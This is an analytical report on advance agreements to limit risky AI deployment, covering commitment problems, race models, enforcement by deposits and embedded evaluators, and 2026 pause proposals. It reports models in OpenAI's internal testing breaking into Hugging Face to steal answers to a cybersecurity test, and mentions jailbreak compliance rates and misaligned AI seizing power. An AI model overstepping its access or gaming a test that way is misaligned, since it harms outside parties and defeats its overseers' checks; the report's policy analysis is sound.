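# Advance agreements on risky AI deployment: how they are made and which can be enforced

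## What it means to agree in advance on AI deployment

An advance agreement on AI deployment sets out when and how a developer may use an AI system, and is made before that system exists or goes into service. The parties can be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, chiefly the United States and China. These agreements range from a single sentence on a company's website to a full draft treaty, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Parties to that treaty would refrain from building AI far more capable than people and would help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop non-parties from building it.

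In June 2026 Anthropic called for a pause in frontier AI development that rival laboratories could verify, and for agreement on it before AI systems take over improving themselves. Such a pause needs a threshold for when progress is too fast, a way to confirm that rivals have stopped, and a body with the authority to call it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that none of these existed.

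### The rival deployment problem

Suppose a government receives convincing evidence that a rival has a better than three in four chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government fears what the rival will do with the system, or what the system will do if the rival has tested it badly. The rival deployment problem is the government's choice between accepting the deployment, seeking an agreement before it happens, and threatening to prevent it.

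Accepting a rival's AI deployment carries no immediate risk of war, and great powers have sometimes made similar choices. The United States let the Soviet Union end its monopoly on the atomic bomb in the 1940s rather than attack, and Britain let the United States overtake it as the leading power. But the rival alone then decides how much testing is enough and what the system is for. Small states may have no other option. A great power that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to accept this.

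Coercion is attractive because it needs nobody's consent. The main current case for it is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner a monopoly of power, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the steps such sabotage could take, from cyberattacks and poisoning models to destroying data centres, and adds that the threat alone might persuade countries to police themselves.

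Sabotage tends only to delay a determined state, and each failure invites a harsher attempt. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges in the late 2000s and set the enrichment programme back without ending it. Between nuclear powers, the harsher attempt could be a war. Analysts disagree widely about how likely that is, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of the range.

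An advance agreement could avoid both unilateral deployment and a fight over it. It might cover which safety tests a system must pass and, more contentiously, which uses and goals the other side will tolerate. But the parties may not find terms, and even if they do, neither may trust the other to keep them. Agreement and coercion also overlap, since a developer that expects sabotage if it refuses to negotiate has a reason to negotiate, and coercion is one of the penalties for breaking a deal.

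This version of the problem assumes that a single system arrives suddenly and changes the balance of power. If progress is gradual and several developers continue to have similar capabilities, there is no single deployment to bargain over. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish or resist it. They argue that the leading state would also have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to a tolerable level. They add that fear of such an advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is impossible.

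It also assumes that governments are in charge, although companies build the leading systems. This matters less than it seems to, because foreign governments may treat a company's model as its country's weapon regardless of the legal position, and companies face a similar choice among themselves, though without the option of military force.

The last assumption, that each side knows how far along the other is, has the worst historical record. The Soviet bomb of 1949 surprised the US government, which then overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s and later missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI is at least as easy to hide. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that a model stronger than its best public one had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Competitors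 learned how strong the model was when OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### What counts as deployment

Because of that example, this report defines deployment broadly. From here on, it means using an AI system in a way that affects the world, including use inside the company that built it. Internal deployment is use by the developer itself, for instance to write code or run AI research, whether or not the system is later released publicly.

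*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal deployment deserves separate attention. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. Those models may have permission to change code or start new training runs, which no outside customer gets. Outsiders can learn about problems with a public release through complaints, press coverage and independent tests, but they see no sign of internal use. Developers will also use the most advanced systems internally first, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) emphasises, so an agreement that covers only public release begins too late.

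Testing a model internally can also harm people outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that models in OpenAI's internal testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Anyone drafting an agreement has to define "deploy", because the law often uses the word narrowly. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines it as making a model available to a third party, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Two laboratories that adopted this definition could use any model internally without breaking their agreement. SB 53 covers internal use through separate duties. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company must explain its safeguards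 before it uses a frontier model extensively in-house, and must periodically report the catastrophic risks of that use.

An advance agreement also needs a trigger, the condition that obliges a party to stop, wait or add safeguards. OpenAI wrote one into its Charter in 2018. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The Charter left the rest to case-by-case agreements, including who would estimate the chance and which projects qualified. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), has no such clause. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments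 and other developers before going further.

### Why the agreement has to come early

A promise about the future is hard to believe if the person who made it will later have strong reasons to break it and nobody will be able to object. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard account, explains how two sides may go to war because of this problem even when they know each other's strength and motives and would both prefer a deal.

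In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value in every period, and one of them is about to become stronger. As an illustration, suppose the thing they divide is worth 1 per year and both states value each year at 90% of the year before. The rising state would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. Fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 1. A permanent even split is worth 5 to each side, more than either can expect from fighting. But from the second year, the rising state can demand 0.9 per year, because the declining state would accept that rather than fight. So even if the declining state got everything in the first year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to it, compared with 4 from attacking at once.

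In general, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war and δ is the weight on the next period. The even split fails because the rising state cannot commit to honoring it after growing stronger. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have liked to promise Austria and Germany restraint in the Balkans. Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia had grown stronger, so the promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing.

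Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of bargaining failure to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. People fear that advanced AI will bring such a shift. Patell and Guest divide the difficulty into two problems. In the "power shift" problem, penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the "type shift" problem, a country's leaders or their aims may change once domination comes within reach, so even a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what the country will do later.

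In reply to Fearon, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up that would strengthen a state only later, the threat of attack deters the build-up from the start and war never comes. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* concludes that preventive war requires uncertainty about the build-up. This offers limited comfort for AI, because a developer can do so much unseen. But it does suggest that better information about each other's projects would be valuable to rivals even without a treaty.

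Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that a company that leaps far ahead of its competitors may escape the usual pressure from customers and lawsuits, both of which act after the damage is done. They conclude that if progress comes in a sudden jump, measures agreed beforehand may work better than liability afterwards.

The parties should therefore bargain while none is sure of winning and each might need the deal's protection. That may still be possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that hardly leaves China unable to respond. Signing early does not solve the commitment problem, and Russia's promise would have been no more credible in 1904. But an early agreement can put inspectors, deposits or technical locks in place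 while the future leader still has a reason to accept them. Its terms will be less precise, because the parties must describe the danger of a system that nobody has yet seen.

### Four tests and three sources of enforcement

Any proposed agreement can be assessed with four questions. Does the text define a breach clearly enough for the parties to recognise one? Would anyone notice a breach? Would a party caught breaking the agreement lose more than it gained? Is the agreement lawful?

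In this report, an agreement is enforceable if others would probably notice a breach and the party responsible would then lose more than it gained. Roughly, if q is the chance that others notice, L the loss that follows and G the gain from the breach, a party can expect to lose by cheating when q × L is larger than G. Unless the agreement clearly defines a breach, the parties will argue about whether one occurred. If the agreement is unlawful, parties that keep it may face penalties.

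Within a country, the loss can come from a court or regulator, which can fine a company or order it to stop. Between states, no court can compel a great power, so the loss usually comes from the other parties, which may stop complying too, impose sanctions, or trust the violator less next time. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with a limit on AI, but concedes that its value is uncertain. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does better by complying as long as the others do. Fearon warns that the prospect of future dealings does not always make an agreement self-enforcing. In his example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not deter either of them, because the one who is shot will not be alive to retaliate.

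Physical and technical limits take away the option to break an agreement. AI chips could block a forbidden training job, or two governments could each hold a key that the other's data centre needs. Patell and Guest call the strongest versions "foreclosure guarantees". They acknowledge that these are difficult to achieve, because an adversary would have to believe both that the limits work and that no secret system exists without them.

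Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that an agreement enforced by monitoring and the threat of withdrawal is probably more stable than one enforced by rules built into the chips. Under monitoring, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the limits the same day, so the rival gains little. Under built-in rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass them can pull ahead while its rival is still bound by them. The exception is a breach that brings a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. With near-real-time monitoring, that would have to happen within something like hours, which they did not find plausible when they wrote.

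### One promise, tested

Two imaginary laboratories, Alder and Birch, promise each other not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate testing. The promise fails because its terms are undefined. Each laboratory can interpret "dangerous" and "adequate" to suit itself, and "deploy" may not cover internal use.

In their second attempt, the two laboratories agree that each will run every new model through a fixed set of 200 research tasks once a month, starting during training. If a model completes half of the tasks unaided, its developer will tell the other laboratory within three days and will not use the model in its own research for 90 days, except for safety tests. The agreement now states what triggers these duties and what would count as a breach.

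Birch still cannot see into Alder's data centres. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of noticing a breach. Each laboratory has deposited $3 billion with a bank, which it forfeits if caught cheating, and 90 days of forbidden research is worth $2 billion to Alder. Alder's expected loss from cheating is only $300 million, so it cheats. If both laboratories admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, the chance of detection might rise to eight in ten. The expected loss is then $2.4 billion, slightly more than the research is worth, and Alder keeps its promise. Alder would still cheat if it came to believe that those 90 days would give it a lead Birch could never close, since that lead would be worth more than any deposit the two could afford. Birch could reduce what Alder stands to gain by threatening to resume its own research the moment it caught Alder.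 Alternatively, the two could fit their research clusters with a lock that needs both laboratories' keys, though this would not stop Alder from using a cluster that Birch didn't know about.

The agreement might also be illegal, because Alder and Birch are competitors who have agreed to hold back work that would improve their products. Askell and colleagues distinguish cooperation on safety from an agreement to stop competing, but a judge might not accept that the 90 days count as cooperation on safety. If the judge struck the agreement down, the court would probably not award Alder's deposit to Birch.

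## Would the parties rather agree or race?

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary laboratories, needed a deposit and outside evaluators because they would otherwise have gained by cheating. In other circumstances, neither would want to cheat. Whether a laboratory wants to cheat depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Game theorists assign each outcome a number, called a payoff, and look for pairs of choices that neither side would regret.

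### When racing pays

Suppose that coming first with a very capable AI system is worth 10 to either of two laboratories, and coming second is worth 2 because the loser can still buy or copy the technology. If both hold back or both race, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it has a three in four chance of coming first. But racing means skipping safety work, so if either laboratory races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Suppose also that there is no such risk if both hold back, an assumption that favors restraint but simplifies the arithmetic.

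The table shows the average payoffs at two levels of risk, with Alder's first. If Alder races alone and avoids disaster, its average payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. With a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the average falls to 7.2.

| | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Alder races alone | 7.2, 3.6 | 4.8, 2.4 |
| Birch races alone | 3.6, 7.2 | 2.4, 4.8 |
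| Both race | 5.4, 5.4 | 3.6, 3.6 |

When the risk is 10%, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 7.2 instead of 6 if Birch holds back, and 5.4 instead of 3.6 if Birch races. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and get 5.4 each when they could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is 40%, Alder would rather hold back if Birch does (6 against 4.8), but would still rather race if Birch races (3.6 against 2.4). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a risk of 25%.

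An agreement would benefit both laboratories at either level of risk. In the assurance game, it would be self-enforcing once each laboratory believed the other would comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would need a penalty that reduced a cheat's payoff by more than 1.2 on average, the difference between 7.2 and 6.

A bigger prize makes racing more tempting, but only up to a point. If coming first were worth 30, the switch would come at a risk of about 30%, and no prize could push it beyond a third, because a disaster destroys the prize too. The value of coming second matters more. If it rose from 2 to 8, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear at any risk above about 5%. Two laboratories could therefore achieve a lot by promising to share the gains, provided the loser could trust the winner to keep that promise.

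Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a general rule for two countries. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both choose once, at the same moment, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

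(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when c is the larger. The left-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by racing alone. For Alder and Birch it would be 0.25 × 8 = 2.

In the RAND model, the harm from a disaster is fixed, so a large enough prize always makes racing worthwhile. This assumption suits a disaster that the winner would survive, such as a wave of cyberattacks, but not a loss of human control over AI, which would leave the winner with no prize. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma, because they have different disasters in mind.

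The model also assumes that both countries have the same estimate of the risk. Suppose Alder puts the chance of disaster at 10% and Birch puts it at 40%. Alder races whatever Birch does. Birch can see that, and by its own estimate it gets 3.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back, so Alder's optimism leads Birch to race too. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their model, and they conclude that cooperation would need both a shared assessment of the danger and a way to verify what the other side is doing.

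### How sure each side must be of the other

Even in an assurance game, Alder has to decide whether to risk cooperating with Birch. In Askell and colleagues' test, a company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Fear of disaster can make up for some lack of trust. At a 30% risk of disaster, Alder should hold back only if it thinks Birch is more than 78% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50% at a 40% risk and 22% at a 60% risk.

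They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence that the other side will cooperate, which they call high trust. The other four are changes in the payoffs:

- **Shared upside:** both gain more from holding back together.
- **Low exposure:** a company that holds back alone loses less.
- **Low advantage:** a company that races alone gains less.
- **Shared downside:** both lose more if everyone races.

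Some of these help more than others. In the 40% case, Alder needs to be 50% sure that Birch will hold back. Adding 1 to the payoff from holding back together lowers that threshold to 35%, while adding 1 to what Alder gets when it holds back alone lowers it to 14%. When a deal is already attractive and the parties are merely nervous, compensating whoever gets left behind helps more than making the deal more attractive.

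In the prisoner's dilemma the same compensation achieves little, because at a 10% risk Alder would race even if it were certain that Birch would hold back. Mutual restraint becomes stable only if someone raises the shared upside or cuts the advantage of cheating. Askell and colleagues point out that liability and regulation already cut that advantage in older industries. They think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety.

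They also describe what their framework leaves out. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and each side may misread what the other has done. Being first may also give little advantage, since late entrants often do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. If so, the temptation to race is weaker than these tables suggest.

### When knowing more makes things worse

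*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race reduces safety when each team can choose any level of precaution. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

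A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners if μ is large.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the races it would have won anyway are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

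s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and a leader with a close rival takes large risks. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by e, the highest level that does not tempt the runner-up to undercut it.

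Setting μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Public information is not always the most dangerous case. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

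This finding is weaker evidence against agreements that rely on inspectors than it seems, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what it learns afterwards. Information can therefore lead a team to cut corners but cannot help anyone catch a cheat. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that the finding could itself do harm, since teams that believed ignorance was safer might become secretive and find it harder to trust one another.

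### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that can react to each other. At every moment, each chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. This risk never falls as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits rise when they advance by the same amount.

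In this model, pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does once the two are level. Whether companies will pace depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an average rate of disaster, the "effective hazard". If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed. Between these cut-offs, both racing and pacing are stable. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1 disasters per unit of time.

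When the risk is low, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, because growth is worth more to them than avoiding the added danger. This case is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would have no reason to sign an agreement, even if the public wanted one. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

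The middle case resembles the assurance game. Both companies would usually prefer to pace, but a company that expects its rival to race will race as well. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. The leader will pause if safety is only slightly behind, but will race on if safety is so far behind that waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. This is another reason to agree early, and it would hold even if the companies fully trusted each other's word.

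Knowing a rival's progress helps when the parties have an agreement to defend, but without one, news that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company that can hide its latest model for a fixed time before deploying it. If it secretly races for a period L before its rival notices, it builds a lead of L(1 − g). With safety advancing at half speed (g = 1/2), six months of secrecy would give it a lead worth three months of flat-out work, which it could keep even if the rival then raced too. When the risk stays in the middle range, the companies keep pacing only if the delay before detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by shortening it.

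Both studies leave out a good deal. Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies and assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. But some safety research needs the most capable models, so slowing AI development could slow safety research too.

Money earned along the way can also tip the balance. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each country sticks to one pace throughout. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the interim return when both hold back and F the return from racing alone, restraint is stable when

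((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The longer AGI is likely to take, the more C and F matter. For companies, F is probably larger than C, since faster development means better products this year. If so, a long wait makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the parties can punish a breach by racing in later rounds.

### The case for a lead and the case against racing

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead of China because the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. AI could remove that limit, and it could also tip the military balance. Anthropic gives the example of its own model Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities unaided. If a Chinese laboratory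 had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

The paper estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. It proposes widening the lead to 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory collects a rival model's answers on a large scale to train its own model. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

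Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It expects that if the United States and China are nearly level, companies will release models without prudent testing and governments will avoid regulating them. It doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful if they led, since only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

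The Armstrong model offers some support for this, because in it a leader that is further ahead chooses more safety. But the size of the lead in the model depends on luck, while a real country has to win its lead by moving fast and holding its rival back, and the rival can respond.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They say the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to. Together, these assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does. Supporters of racing add that AGI would bring huge benefits, that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that self-improving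 AI could bring AGI quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting all four assumptions and arguing that racing is still too dangerous. They list five routes to catastrophe:

- misaligned AI takes power;
- someone uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else;
- a rival starts a war to prevent that;
- a series of smaller disruptions ends in collapse;
- people hand over control to AI little by little.

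The routes rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others. If each of the five had only a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, close to the probability at which Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

They then question the assumptions, arguing that coming first may not bring a decisive advantage and that a country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think cooperation and deterrence can influence what the opponent does.

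In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to the United States and China. A country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Like Patell and Guest, they think fear alone could start the war. Unlike missiles, AI is hard to count, so each side may misjudge the balance of power, and a government that feared a first strike could be quick to attack in a crisis. Their main factual claim is that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

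The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think a close race is bad for safety and want talks with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race as having an end point, which is a decisive advantage. Anthropic expects no end point, so *2028* falls partly outside the view they argue against.

Anthropic and Rendall et al. disagree about what China would do if the United States slowed down. Anthropic describes a Chinese government that is highly motivated to lead and has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and chips. Rendall et al. think China has not yet committed to a race and that the United States might provoke it into one by racing. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can spend heavily on AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. Whether China would return American restraint depends on its leaders' intentions, which evidence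 about its capabilities does not settle.

The camps also disagree about which outcome is worst. Anthropic counts Chinese leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. That gives coming second a very low value in the payoff table, which makes racing attractive even at a high risk of disaster. Its critics give more weight to disasters that would destroy the winner too. The camps also disagree about what a lead is for. Anthropic expects the leader to use its lead to be more cautious and to bargain from a stronger position. But China would worry, like the declining state in Fearon's model, that a partner growing stronger will ask for more later. A large American lead might therefore make China more interested in a deal but less confident that it would hold.

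### The 2026 offers to slow down

Three weeks after *2028*, Anthropic called for a verifiable pause in a 4 June post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute. According to heise's *Skynet scenario*, the post said that if a way to check on rivals existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. OpenAI, by contrast, had said the day before that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace, and that democratic governments must set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).

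The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July. One version listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a later count of 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not promise a slowdown, and it says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

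In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, one of the essay's three steps, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps are limits agreed among companies in democracies and then among governments, so they depend on others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk also said that AI development needed to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the leaders who backed Amodei's call.

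The companies' offers don't establish that they are in an assurance game, in which they would need only a way to trust each other. A party in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (6 against 5.4 at the 10% risk), so it would sign a deal that bound its rival, and then cheat if it could. Asking for verification doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both kinds of party need to know what the other is doing. Even a company that would rather race than pace could make the same offer to help its reputation, if it expected nobody to meet its conditions.

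A company's call for a pause can easily look self-interested. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before its June post. A pause would also keep companies in their current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead, while a loosely enforced one would give those behind time to catch up.

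Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a sharper test of sincerity. The laboratory with the best model could stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. It would soon start advancing again, because rivals could use the model to build a better one. But Howard's broader complaint has some force, because Anthropic was still using its best model to advance the frontier while it called for the option of a pause.

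A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its offers that it would rather agree than race. Admitting outside evaluators exposes a company's secrets and mistakes, and a company that planned to cheat would have more to fear from those evaluators. According to ABC News, OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Both steps are much smaller sacrifices than slowing down would be, so neither shows what a company would do with a large lead at stake.

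The offers may still have changed what the companies expected of one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. That matters in an assurance game, because each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A chief executive who privately favours restraint but thinks every rival wants to race will race. After September, the heads of several American companies could no longer assume that the others wanted to race. But they learned nothing new about what a Chinese developer would accept, and President Trump, whose government would have to negotiate with China, was pushing back against the idea.

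Amodei's essay also argues that slowing the most dangerous kind of progress, AI that improves itself, from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer. If so, a speed limit would greatly benefit both sides and should appeal to Beijing as much as to Washington. But the sacrifice stays small only if both sides keep to the limit. If AI speeds up its own development, small differences in speed compound, and a country that kept to "somewhat fast" while its rival secretly ran at "extremely fast" could soon be far behind.

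## Defining a risky deployment in advance

Two companies that agree to limit risky deployments need a trigger that both would recognise, and they have to define it before anyone has built the system in question. A limit such as "only somewhat fast" would not work, because neither company could tell when the other had exceeded it. Drafters have mostly considered five kinds of trigger: the computing power used in training, dangerous capabilities, the probability of harm, the rate of progress, and past incidents.

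### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. In its framework, each company would set in advance the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. A company that could not keep a model's risk below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways.

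About a dozen of the twenty companies published a framework. Most of their thresholds describe a capability in words. Anthropic's covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework referred to "meaningful" help for novices, and Meta's depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Each company would decide whether its own model met these descriptions.

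Elon Musk's company xAI said publicly that it would deploy a system that answered fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests and lied in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty. An outsider could check both figures, but a model that lied in 49% of the cases would still meet the honesty threshold. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25. A developer can work out the figure before training starts. For example, a hundred thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days.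 An outsider who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can roughly check the figure.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can know beforehand that the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. Its weakness is that it measures what went into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount.

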